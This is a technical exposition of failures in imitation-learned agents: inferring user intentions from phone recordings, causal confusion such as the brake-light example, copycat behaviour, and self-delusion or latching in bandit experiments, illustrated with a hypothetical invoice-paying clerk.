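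A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 people's ordinary phone use in March and April 2024. When the phone detected a switch between apps, the participant wrote a short statement of what they intended. This produced 13,149 stated intentions. Yan and colleagues added 59,362 artificial ones, which language models wrote and an agent carried out on simulated phones. They used the artificial data only for training and tested only on data from real people.

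The first test was to divide a stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, identified the right groups of actions 12% of the time before training and every time after it. Finding the groups may have been fairly easy, because participants stated their intentions when they changed apps, and a change of app is visible.

Describing the intentions was harder. The model's score for similarity in meaning rose from 0.24 to 0.49, with a maximum of 1. The team examined 100 correctly divided recordings and found that most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or lacked details. GPT-4 had often made the same kind of error in the Google test.

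A perfect description might still omit the person's reasons. One of the paper's examples of an intention is "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" (a Chinese delivery service). This describes the order precisely but omits whether the coffee is for the user or a visitor, and what the user would want if the shop had run out.

### Whether a longer history helps

If one recording doesn't show which of two goals a person had, a longer record of their behaviour might. In another test, Yan and colleagues gave models a person's previous 50 intentions, the time and a profile based on past behaviour, and asked them to predict the next intention. The best model did well, choosing the right category out of about 120 in 54.2% of cases, up from 37.8% before training.

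The models were much less accurate when their history described individual actions instead of past intentions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 34.5% to 12.0%, and the accuracy of a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained for the task fell from 50.0% to 8.5%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the action records and the difficulty of seeing larger goals in small steps. This is discouraging for a company that has months of clicks but no stated tasks, because it lacks the more useful kind of history.

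The full system had to infer past intentions from recordings, predict the next one and carry it out, and it completed 22.7% of tasks at best. When the team gave the same agent the participant's true next intention, it completed 47.6%. Wrong predictions so prevented about half of its potential successes, but it still failed more than half the time even with the correct intention.

The history's contribution is less clear. The profiles summarise what people usually do, so much of the predictive accuracy probably comes from habit. Whether habit can substitute for hidden context depends on how stable that context is.

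Suppose 200 of the clerk's 1,000 invoices come from suppliers whom the managers always refuse because of an old quarrel. The quarrel never appears in the recordings, but the suppliers' names predict every Hold, so an agent with a long enough history can get all 1,000 decisions right.

Now suppose the managers judge each invoice separately. They approve 95% of the 500 invoices from one group of suppliers and 65% of the 500 from another. An agent can learn both rates from a long history, but Pay is still the more likely action for either group. An agent that always takes the most likely action therefore pays all 1,000 invoices, including 25 unapproved ones from the first group and 175 from the second. It makes 200 mistakes, the same number as an agent that knows nothing about the suppliers.

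The history would still be useful to an agent that could ask questions. It could avoid 175 of the 200 unauthorised payments by checking every invoice from the second group with a manager, but this would take 500 calls.

In the quarrel example, the agent has learned to hold invoices from certain suppliers, while the clerk's rule is to hold invoices that the manager refuses. If the quarrel ends, the clerk can start paying the same day, but the agent will keep holding the invoices until someone corrects it or it sees enough new examples.

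To test whether a model has learned something about people's circumstances or only their routines, one could score its predictions only on occasions when people broke those routines. An average over all occasions includes many on which knowing the routine is enough to predict what someone will do. A model that had learned about circumstances should keep more of its accuracy on the unusual occasions than one that hadn't.

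Yan and colleagues propose adding longer memories and more signals, such as weather, location and the user's emotions. Some of these would reveal hidden context. Rain, for instance, might explain why someone who normally walks has ordered a taxi. But collecting these signals would require much more intrusive recording, which might still miss a manager's decision on an invoice.

As a simpler safeguard, the agent in their design also shows the user its predicted intention and waits for confirmation before acting. It can also discard any prediction with a confidence score below 0.60. Another model estimates that score, so it can be high even when neither model has seen the missing fact. The user may know that fact and can reject the prediction.

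## The brake light: copying a sign of the action instead of its cause

Someone reading a recording of another person's work can infer the wrong goal from it. An agent trained on the recording can also make the simpler mistake of reacting to the wrong thing on the screen. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this mistake causal confusion, in which a learner takes something that accompanies the demonstrator's action to be its cause.

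### The light on the dashboard

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by imitating a person. The images it trains on show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light without learning that drivers brake for pedestrians. A second network trains on the same images with the dashboard covered, so it has to predict braking from the road. Both make few errors on the recordings, but only the second drives well.

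The two networks are hypothetical, but simple arithmetic shows why the first would fail. Suppose that in a drive of 100 video frames, a pedestrian is in the road from frame 41 to frame 50, and the driver brakes in exactly those frames. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, so it is on from frame 42 to frame 51. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on agrees with the driver on 98 of the 100 frames. It is wrong only at frame 41, when the driver starts braking, and frame 51, when the driver stops. But when it controls the car, this policy never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

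De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. At time $t$ the learner sees variables $X_1^t, \ldots, X_n^t$, and the demonstrator takes action $A^t$. Some of the variables, such as the pedestrian, affect the action. The rest are nuisance variables, which don't affect the action but may still correlate with it. The correlation comes from the previous variables and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, which are a confounder because they influence all the current variables and the current action. For example, suppose the driver saw a pedestrian a moment ago and braked. Braking switched the light on, and the pedestrian is still in the road, so the light is on when the driver brakes again.

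Developers usually test a clone on recordings held back from training. That test can't reveal this fault, because the same driver made those recordings and the light followed the brake in them too. The correlation breaks only when the network drives, because the light then reflects the network's own braking.

To tell a cause from a nuisance variable, we need to know what the driver would do if someone set the variable from outside, written $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$. If a mechanic disconnected the light from the pedal and switched it on and off by hand, the driver would still brake for pedestrians and ignore the light. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can correctly predict how the driver would respond to every such intervention only if it has the right causal graph.

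Ordinary recordings contain no such experiments, and statistical analysis may not make up for their absence. One standard method tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous moment is known. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, two variables were causes of the action and one was a nuisance. Each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action. Once the previous moment was known, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable carried the most. Anyone relying on this test would have concluded that none of the three affected the driver. The test failed because the previous moment largely determines the present one, so the present adds almost no information. A constant goal causes the same problem, so the test could also lead to the conclusion that a computer-use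 agent's written instruction had no effect on what the demonstrator did.

### Adding the previous action

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues took five standard tasks and gave the learner one extra input, the demonstrator's previous action. The tasks were MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol in a corner of the picture. The comparison learners had the same network design and demonstrations, but they saw no symbol in the games and received random noise instead of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper.

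The learners without the extra information approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The learners with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the extra information lowered the network's error on held-out demonstrations but made it play worse, so a developer who chose between the two networks by held-out error would have picked the wrong one.

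The demonstrators in these tests were other trained networks. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with human players on 15 Atari games, and the results support the original finding. Ordinary behaviour cloning scored lower in every game when the training images showed the previous action. The score fell only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway, but from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert.

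### More history, worse driving

Nobody deliberately puts the previous action in the corner of an office worker's screen. But a learner that receives a history of earlier observations can often work out the previous action for itself. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues (a different group from the AgentNet team), who trained networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

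| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. It is weaker evidence than their own tests provide, because the history contained useful information as well as clues to the previous action, and the collision counts varied widely.

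*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "copycat problem" to this version of the fault, in which the learner mostly repeats what the demonstrator just did. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the problem differs from overfitting, because the error is low on held-out recordings as well as on the training set. Hiding the list of past actions is not enough to prevent it, because imitators commonly recover those actions from the sequence of images (*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021).

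Researchers still disagree about why giving a learner a history can worsen its performance. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations, so the learner could not run short of data or memorise a fixed set. Giving it a history still lowered its prediction error and could still worsen its performance. Park and Levine suggest that the learner may be copying the previous action, or that a longer input may simply give it more ways to meet something unfamiliar once its own actions start to differ from the demonstrator's, but they have no conclusive answer yet.

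Computer-use agents normally receive a history of their own actions too, but exact copying is probably less of a risk with office recordings than with driving or games. Processing like AgentNet's merges runs of the same input into single steps, so far fewer steps repeat the one before. An agent may still learn the subtler shortcut of continuing a familiar sequence, such as pressing Pay because the last three steps usually lead to it.

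### Searching for the right variables

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, they train a single network that can act on any subset of the variables. A list $G$ of ones and zeros marks which variables the network may use, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each variable is multiplied by its own one or zero, so the excluded ones become zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an excluded variable from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, $G$ changes at random, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the variables that remain. In the driving example, one setting of $G$ gives a policy that uses the light and ignores the road, and another gives the reverse.

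The second stage looks for the best $G$. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ subsets, which is over a billion for the 30 variables used in Pong. To avoid trying them all, the method gives each variable a single weight, tries some subsets, and raises the weights of variables that tend to appear in the successful ones. It can measure success in two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The learner acts in the environment and collects situations in which the different subsets disagree most about what to do. An expert says what they would do in those situations, and each subset gets a score for how well it predicts the answers.
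- **Policy execution.** The learner plays whole episodes using one subset at a time, and each subset's score is the total reward it earned. No expert is needed, but something has to supply the reward.

The driving example shows why either would work. A policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the road give the same action on most recorded frames, but different actions when a pedestrian appears and the light is off. One answer from the driver about that case, or one bad drive, is therefore enough to tell the two policies apart.

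On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution closed most of the gap within tens of episodes and identified the true causes. It also worked on the Atari games. In Pong, the method kept the parts of the picture that represented the ball and paddles and discarded the digit showing the previous action.

With the same small number of queries, the expert-query version of the search earned higher rewards on both MountainCar and Hopper than DAgger, which asks the expert to label situations that the learner itself reaches. In a later test on the same confounded tasks, DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach comparable rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The search needs fewer queries because it uses the answers only to choose among policies that the network has already learned, whereas DAgger uses them to train the policy itself.

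The method has several limits. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. The search also needs variables that each represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's variables together, the average reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). For the games, they first had to train another network to break each picture into separate factors, which reduced performance somewhat. A desktop screenshot, with its menus, windows and small text, would be much harder to separate. They also tested the method only on tasks where they had added the nuisance variable.

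### When the cause is not on the screen

In all these experiments, the learner relied on the wrong variable even though its input included the true cause. The pedestrian was in the picture, and so were Pong's ball and paddles.

When the demonstrator relied on hidden context, the recording may not contain the right variable for the agent to choose. The clerk's approvals happened by phone, so the agent can't learn about them from any combination of the screen's contents.

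The two problems can also combine when something visible happens to accompany the missing cause. Suppose an assistant in the clerk's office hears about most of the managers' approvals and puts a green label on those invoices for her own filing. The clerk never looks at the labels. The assistant labels 760 of the 800 approved invoices and, by mistake, 20 of the 200 refused ones. An agent that pays exactly the labelled invoices will match the clerk on 940 of 1,000 recordings, compared with 800 for an agent that always pays.

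Then the assistant changes her filing system and labels every invoice that arrives. The results for 1,000 invoices, with the managers still approving 800, would be:

| | Unapproved invoices paid, old labels | Approved invoices held, old labels | Unapproved invoices paid, new labels | Approved invoices held, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that pays labelled invoices | 20 | 40 | 200 | 0 |
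| Agent that ignores labels and always pays | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The label is like the brake light in that it is a sign of the approval and doesn't influence the clerk. But covering the label doesn't help, although covering the dashboard did. An agent that can't see the label defaults to paying everything, so it does worse under the old system and no better under the new one.

The search over subsets wouldn't solve this either. If it ran under the old system, with the clerk answering queries about real invoices, it would keep the label, because the label predicts the clerk's answers well. A stricter experiment would attach labels at random. The clerk would still pay 80% of both labelled and unlabelled invoices, showing that the label doesn't cause payment. The agent would then have the right causal graph for everything on the screen, with nothing there affecting the decision, but it would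 still need the manager's answer to pay the right invoices. If the agent could attach labels itself, it might also start treating its own guesses as evidence.

More data also affects the two cases differently. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, built a small version of the driving problem with an obstacle, a brake light and three random distractors. Networks with at least one nonlinear layer eventually learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned it faster. This makes sense because the obstacle predicts every braking decision in the recordings, whereas the light is wrong whenever the driver starts or stops braking. With enough training on those few frames, a network can learn to use the obstacle instead of the light. In the invoice example, however many recordings the agent has, the label is still the best predictor on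 the screen, so more data would only make the agent rely on it more confidently.

### Where the demonstrator was looking

Later researchers have tried less resource-intensive ways of getting a learner to rely on the right variables. Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to discourage copying. Their method worked well on six simulated control tasks but brought no significant improvement when the learner worked from images.

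Banayeeanzade and colleagues used an eye tracker. People tend to look at what matters for their next action, so a record of their gaze may show which parts of the image influenced them. The researchers turned each gaze point into a soft spot on the image, and added fainter spots for where the player had just looked and was about to look. Training then had two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

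The first term is the usual cloning loss. The second grows when the areas that most activate the network differ from the areas where the person looked, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Only recording requires the eye tracker, since the trained agent works from images alone.

They recorded 1,160 minutes of Atari play. Compared with ordinary cloning, the gaze term raised scores by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% when the images included a symbol showing the previous action. If gaze helps with causal confusion, the gain should be larger with the symbol, because players had no reason to look at it. But the gaze term recovered only part of the loss caused by the symbol. In Qbert, it raised the score from 3,597 to 5,840, still well below the 8,646 that ordinary cloning achieved without the symbol. The method also improved results in a driving simulator by a little over 8%.

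The method assumes that nuisance variables don't attract the demonstrator's gaze, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. They also say they didn't design it for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the order of events. An eye tracker might usefully show that the clerk ignored the green label, but it can't show what the manager said on the phone.

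Recording speech might capture the missing cause. For *Game-TARS* (2025), an agent that plays games with a keyboard and mouse, ByteDance's Seed team asked players to say what they were thinking as they played, at least three times a minute. A clerk working this way could say "the manager approved it", which would record the cause, though the agent would still have to ask about each new invoice. However, some players stopped playing while they talked, so many of their thoughts were attached to moments when they did nothing.

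Other fixes have been specific to one kind of task. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct a robot's main policy whenever a human operator took over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time without corrections and 95.0% with them. When the small network could also see the main policy's proposed action, success fell to 40.0%. They prove that with this extra input, the small network has to learn the whole task from scratch instead of a correction, however much data it has. This problem is quite different from a misleading brake light, but removing an input fixed it too. From their review of earlier work, Guo and colleagues conclude that no fix for one form of causal confusion has been shown to work on another, apart from the demanding option of repeatedly consulting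 an expert. They note that some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame the learner's drift into unfamiliar situations.

### Tests on agents that use a keyboard and mouse

No published experiment appears to test an office computer-use agent for causal confusion the way de Haan and colleagues tested their game-playing agents. The closest evidence comes from agents that play video games through an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

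*Game-TARS* found that over 90% of the recorded actions repeated the one before, partly because the recordings captured an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds. It therefore reduced the weight of repeated actions in training, halving it with each further repetition. This lowered the agent's overall accuracy on held-out recordings from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on steps where the action changed from 12% to 39%. In live Minecraft tests, its success rate rose from 37.8% to 42.3% on tasks involving menus and crafting screens, and from 14.5% to 22.2% in combat. This is good evidence that the original agent had relied heavily on copying the previous action and that its overall accuracy had hidden the problem. It doesn't show what the improved agent was responding to when it chose a new action.

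Yue and colleagues measured the same habit more directly in a different game-playing agent. They replaced about half of the past images with images from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions the same, and measured how much the agent's predictions changed. A small change would suggest that the agent was mostly following its past actions. Predictions generally changed more in larger models and in models with more training data, except when data was very scarce. But the score shows only that an agent uses the images, so an agent that braked in response to the brake light would also score well.

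Two studies of office-style agents show which inputs an agent depends on. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) gave agents a screen image that conflicted with the underlying list of page elements. Two agents that answered with screen coordinates followed the list in only 2% to 7% of tests, while one that answered by naming an element from the list followed it in 96% to 97%. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) changed the appearance of web pages but kept the target element, to test whether agents could still find it. Neither study compares the inputs an agent depends on with what had influenced a human demonstrator.

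A similar fault can arise without any demonstrator. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning sometimes chose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the cue and the tool went together less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding the agents for using tools only when necessary removed it altogether.

Lists of common errors are unlikely to reveal causal confusion, because a wrong click looks the same whatever caused it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of computer-use agents into four types, such as misreading the screen and missing the intended button. An agent that paid an invoice because of a green label would probably count as having misunderstood the task. The paper also found that extra information can hurt. An agent given full screenshots from earlier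 tasks misread the screen slightly less often, but the share of tasks in which it missed its target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. It received those screenshots after training, so the result is weak evidence about what it had learned from demonstrations.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to train two agents on the same AgentNet recordings, adding a small symbol for the previous action to one agent's screenshots. Both agents would then attempt live tasks, with the symbol still shown to the agent trained with it. If that agent predicted held-out clicks better than the other but completed fewer tasks, it would have the same fault as the Pong player. To test the effect of hidden context, researchers could give some demonstrators instructions by phone and add a label that usually matched those instructions, then change how the label was assigned before testing the agent.

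## The five-armed bandit: an agent that takes its own guess as evidence

An agent can mistake a green label for a manager's approval because the two usually occur together in the recordings. Its own earlier actions can mislead it in the same way. In a recording, each click by an informed person is a clue to what that person knew. When the agent takes control, it clicks without that knowledge, but its policy still responds to each click as if an informed person had made it.

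*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error a self-delusion and explains it with a game small enough to work out by hand.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes, chosen at random with equal probability, holds a prize, and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens that one. A model then trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

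Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the expert opens. From enough recordings, the model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both facts are true of the expert, and they make the model a good predictor. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there.

The trouble starts when the model plays the game itself. It has no information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

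$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12} = 1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have assigned the same probability to box 2 if it had picked that box instead. Its predicted win rate is therefore 100%, but it wins only half the time.

The faulty term is $P(a=1\mid\theta=1)=1$. This describes the expert, who went to box 1 because the prize was there. The model tossed a coin, so its chance of picking box 1 was ½ wherever the prize was. Putting ½ in place of both the 1 and the 0 gives the right answer, which is that the model still doesn't know. In the notation for setting a variable from outside,

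$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

The result of the action is still evidence, since a frog in box 1 shows that the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

This rule depends on whether the hidden fact or the action came first. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the model picked, picking box 1 would put the prize there. Likewise, an agent that has pressed Pay can conclude that the invoice is paid, but not that a manager approved the payment, because the manager decided before the agent acted.

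Suppose the clerk handles invoices in batches of ten, and a manager phones once per batch to approve or refuse all of it. Managers approve 80% of batches. In the recordings, the clerk's first decision in a batch always matches the other nine. A clone that samples its actions will therefore pay the first invoice with a probability of 80% and, with that Pay in its history, almost always pay the other nine. Over 100 batches, it should pay 16 of the 20 refused batches in full and hold 16 of the 80 approved ones. That makes 320 wrong decisions in 1,000, the same total as when the manager judged each invoice separately. But the mistakes now come ten at a time, and the decisions within each batch look as consistent as the clerk's.

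### One pull of the bandit

The prize game ends after one choice, so the model has no chance to correct itself. To study longer tasks, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, trying to find the one that gives the most reward.

In their version, each of the five arms is equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent knows all these probabilities but not which arm is best.

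Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is the best started at 0.20. To update it, the agent compares how likely this event would be if arm 3 were the best with how likely it would be if another arm were:

| How the agent treats its own pull | If arm 3 is the best | If a given other arm is the best | New belief in arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 0.33 |
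| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.077 |

The agent that treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's becomes more confident in that arm even though it paid nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm, but a failure to pay is only three times as likely if it isn't. The false evidence from the pull therefore outweighs the evidence from the failure, and each failed pull doubles the odds on arm 3 against any other arm. After five failures, the agent's belief in arm 3 is 0.89. An agent that treats its pulls as interventions would have a belief of about 0.001.

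Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of agent. These are the first of each, with arm 1 as the best arm and a 1 in the last column for each pull that paid:

| How the agent treats its own pulls | Arms pulled | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choices | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 10000 00100 00100 01010 |
| As interventions | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 00011 10001 11011 11101 |

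The first agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of its 20 turns, won five times and never tried the best arm. It was unlucky to win early on arm 3, but it kept pulling that arm even after the next five pulls won nothing. The second agent tried four of the five arms, settled on arm 1 and won 12 times. In the other runs, one agent of the first kind settled on a different wrong arm, and one found the best arm after a lucky start. All three agents of the second kind ended on arm 1.

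The second agent explores using Thompson sampling, a well-known method. At each turn, it picks a possible best arm at random according to its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if that arm were the best. As evidence against an arm builds up, the agent tries it less often.

### How latching sets in

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls the first agent's behaviour latching, because the agent repeats its own earlier action. They cite reports of driving systems that kept repeating a steering, braking or acceleration command. They wanted to find out when an agent with a long enough history can work out the hidden context and when it will latch instead.

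They use a contextual Markov decision process. As in the set-up for the clerk, only the expert sees the context $c$, and the learner has just the history $h_t$, here made up of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$. The context stays fixed for the whole task and may affect how the state changes after an action, which is how the learner can hope to discover it. If $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, two different beliefs about the context are possible:

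$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

The only difference is the factor $\pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)$, the probability that the expert would have taken each past action in that context. It belongs in the formula only when the expert, rather than the learner, took the actions.

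Behaviour cloning uses the first formula without anyone choosing it. The clone learns its weights for the possible contexts from recordings in which the demonstrator took all the earlier actions. Cloning is off-policy, meaning that the agent learns only from situations the demonstrator reached. An on-policy method also trains the agent on situations it reaches itself, so the history includes the agent's own actions during training, as it will in use.

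Swamy and colleagues compared the two beliefs on five-armed bandits where a noisy signal after each pull indicates whether the arm was right. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the signal was wrong. For each setting, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether the agent still made more mistakes than the expert. The on-policy agent matched the expert in every setting where the signal carried any information. The off-policy agent matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, with a sharp boundary between them. When it failed, it picked an arm at random and repeated it for the whole run, so it was right in about one trial in five.

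Some rough arithmetic shows why the boundary is sharp. Take an expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time, as before, and an agent that keeps pulling one wrong arm. Each pull multiplies the odds on that arm, compared with the right one, by 6. The signal pushes the odds back down, but if it is wrong 25% of the time, it divides them by only about 1.7 per pull on average. At a 10% error rate it divides them by 5.8, which is still not enough. At 9% it divides them by 6.7, and the agent's belief in the wrong arm begins to shrink. The agent's occasional pulls of other arms shift the exact crossing point. A small improvement in the signal can therefore determine whether the agent ever escapes.

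A worse expert can produce a better clone. If the expert picked the best arm only 40% of the time and each other arm 15% of the time, each pull would multiply the clone's odds that the pulled arm is best by only 2.7, so a poorer signal could outweigh it. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, the off-policy agent coped with noisier signals when the expert made more mistakes. A skilled and consistent clerk is the demonstrator most likely to produce latching, because each of the clerk's actions reveals so much.

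These bandit agents were given the true probabilities and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so their latching doesn't come from a shortage of data or a weak model. They don't show how strongly a trained network would latch.

### Running at a speed that only the expert knows

To test trained networks, Swamy and colleagues used two simulated animals, HalfCheetah and Ant, that earn reward for running at a target speed. The target changed at random from one episode to the next, and only the expert always knew it. In HalfCheetah, the learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, the learner had no information about the target for the first 200 steps and was then told it.

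They compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, an on-policy method. One version of each learner saw only the current state, and the other also saw recent states and actions, covering five steps in all. The history should have helped in HalfCheetah, where a few recent readings of "too fast" and "too slow" help locate the target.

Behaviour cloning performed worse with the history on both tasks. DAgger did not decline sharply, and with enough time in a run, it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. In Ant, all the learners improved when the target appeared at step 200, but the DAgger learners improved most.

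Comparing the two cloned versions is more informative because both trained on the same 25 demonstrations. DAgger started with those demonstrations, then received expert labels for nine further rounds of the learner's own runs, a total of 180 runs for HalfCheetah. It had the same computing budget as cloning but more labelled situations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Each result averages only four training runs.

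### Early mistakes and late mistakes

Swamy and colleagues support these results with a theorem about the average imitation gap on very long tasks. For a task of $T$ steps, this gap, $\mathrm{AIG}(\pi,T)$, is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's.

The theorem measures the learner's error at each step $t$ in two ways. The on-policy error $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ compares the learner with the expert on histories that the learner produced. The off-policy error $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ compares them on histories that the expert produced. A further term, $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$, measures how much the history still fails to reveal about the context at that step. The bounds are

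$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathrm{AIG}(\pi,T) \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$$

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathrm{AIG}(\pi,T) \le \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left[\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)+\delta_{\text{off}}(t)\right]$$

$\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in the task, and $H$ limits how much the expert can lose in recovering from any single mistake. The on-policy guarantee depends only on late mistakes, while the off-policy guarantee depends on the sum of all mistakes, including those made before the learner could have known the context.

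Suppose a learner's error halves at every step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. If this is its on-policy error, the first bound is zero, so the learner eventually does as well as the expert on average. If it is its off-policy error, the errors sum to 1 even without the $\delta$ terms, so the second bound guarantees very little. A similar result holds for methods in which the learner acts in the environment and tries to match the expert's rewards without asking the expert anything.

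A weak guarantee doesn't prove that a method will fail, so Swamy and colleagues add an example in which it does. A learner walks along a cliff and steps off at step $t$ with a probability of $1/(t+1)$. Its error shrinks towards zero, but the chance that it is still on the path after $T$ steps is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\cdots\times\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}$$

After 99 steps this is 1%. Since a fallen learner earns nothing more, it eventually loses almost all of the expert's average reward. The paper's formula for the loss grows without limit, which is impossible for an average of bounded rewards. The formula apparently counts falls by learners that have already fallen. The example still shows that errors can add up to certain failure even if they fade away.

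On-policy learning matches the expert in the long run under a condition that Swamy and colleagues call asymptotic realizability. The history must eventually reveal enough about the context, and the learner must be able to represent a policy whose errors then shrink to zero. The learner needn't be able to copy the expert at the start of a task. When it learns from the expert's labels, $H$ must also stay limited. At the cliff, $H$ grows with the length of the task because nobody can climb back up, so the on-policy guarantee doesn't help much there either.

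### When the guess does no harm

If the screen shows the context before the agent acts, self-delusion can't arise. Once the agent knows $\theta$, its own action adds no information about $\theta$, so treating the action as evidence or as an intervention gives the same prediction. An approval field on the invoice form would prevent self-delusion in the clerk's clone. Ortega and colleagues think the observations in many practical domains are informative enough to make the error negligible.

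If the context becomes clear only later, the agent needs a chance to recover, but that isn't enough on its own. Each mistake in the bandit uses up only one pull, yet the off-policy agent still latched because it gave its own pulls more weight than their results.

Suppose that, in the invoice example, the bank returns every unapproved payment within seconds. An agent that treats its own clicks as interventions would begin each batch with the same 80% guess as the clone. In a refused batch, it would pay one invoice, see the money come back and hold the rest. In an approved batch, it would occasionally hold an invoice before paying one, see that payment go through and pay the others. Over 1,000 invoices, it would make about 20 unauthorised payments and 20 needless holds. A clone that takes its first click as evidence and repeats it for the rest of the batch would make 160 of each. Its recordings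 contain no returned payments, so nothing in them would train it to stop.

This depends on the bank returning the money. If the payment had gone to a fraudster who emptied the account, the first mistake in each batch would be permanent. Even an on-policy agent would keep guessing if no sign of the manager's decision ever appeared.

### Teaching the agent on its own history

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the right belief without anyone having to write down the formula for it. They call it counterfactual teaching. In the bandit, each step would go as follows:

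1. The agent gives a probability for each arm that the expert might pull next.
2. It picks an arm at random according to those probabilities and pulls it.
3. The expert, who knows the best arm, names the arm they would have pulled at that point.
4. The agent's loss is $-\log P(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the expert's choice.
5. The agent's own pull and its result go into the history. The expert's choice doesn't.

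The loss ignores which arm the agent actually pulled. It depends only on how much probability the agent had given to the expert's choice.

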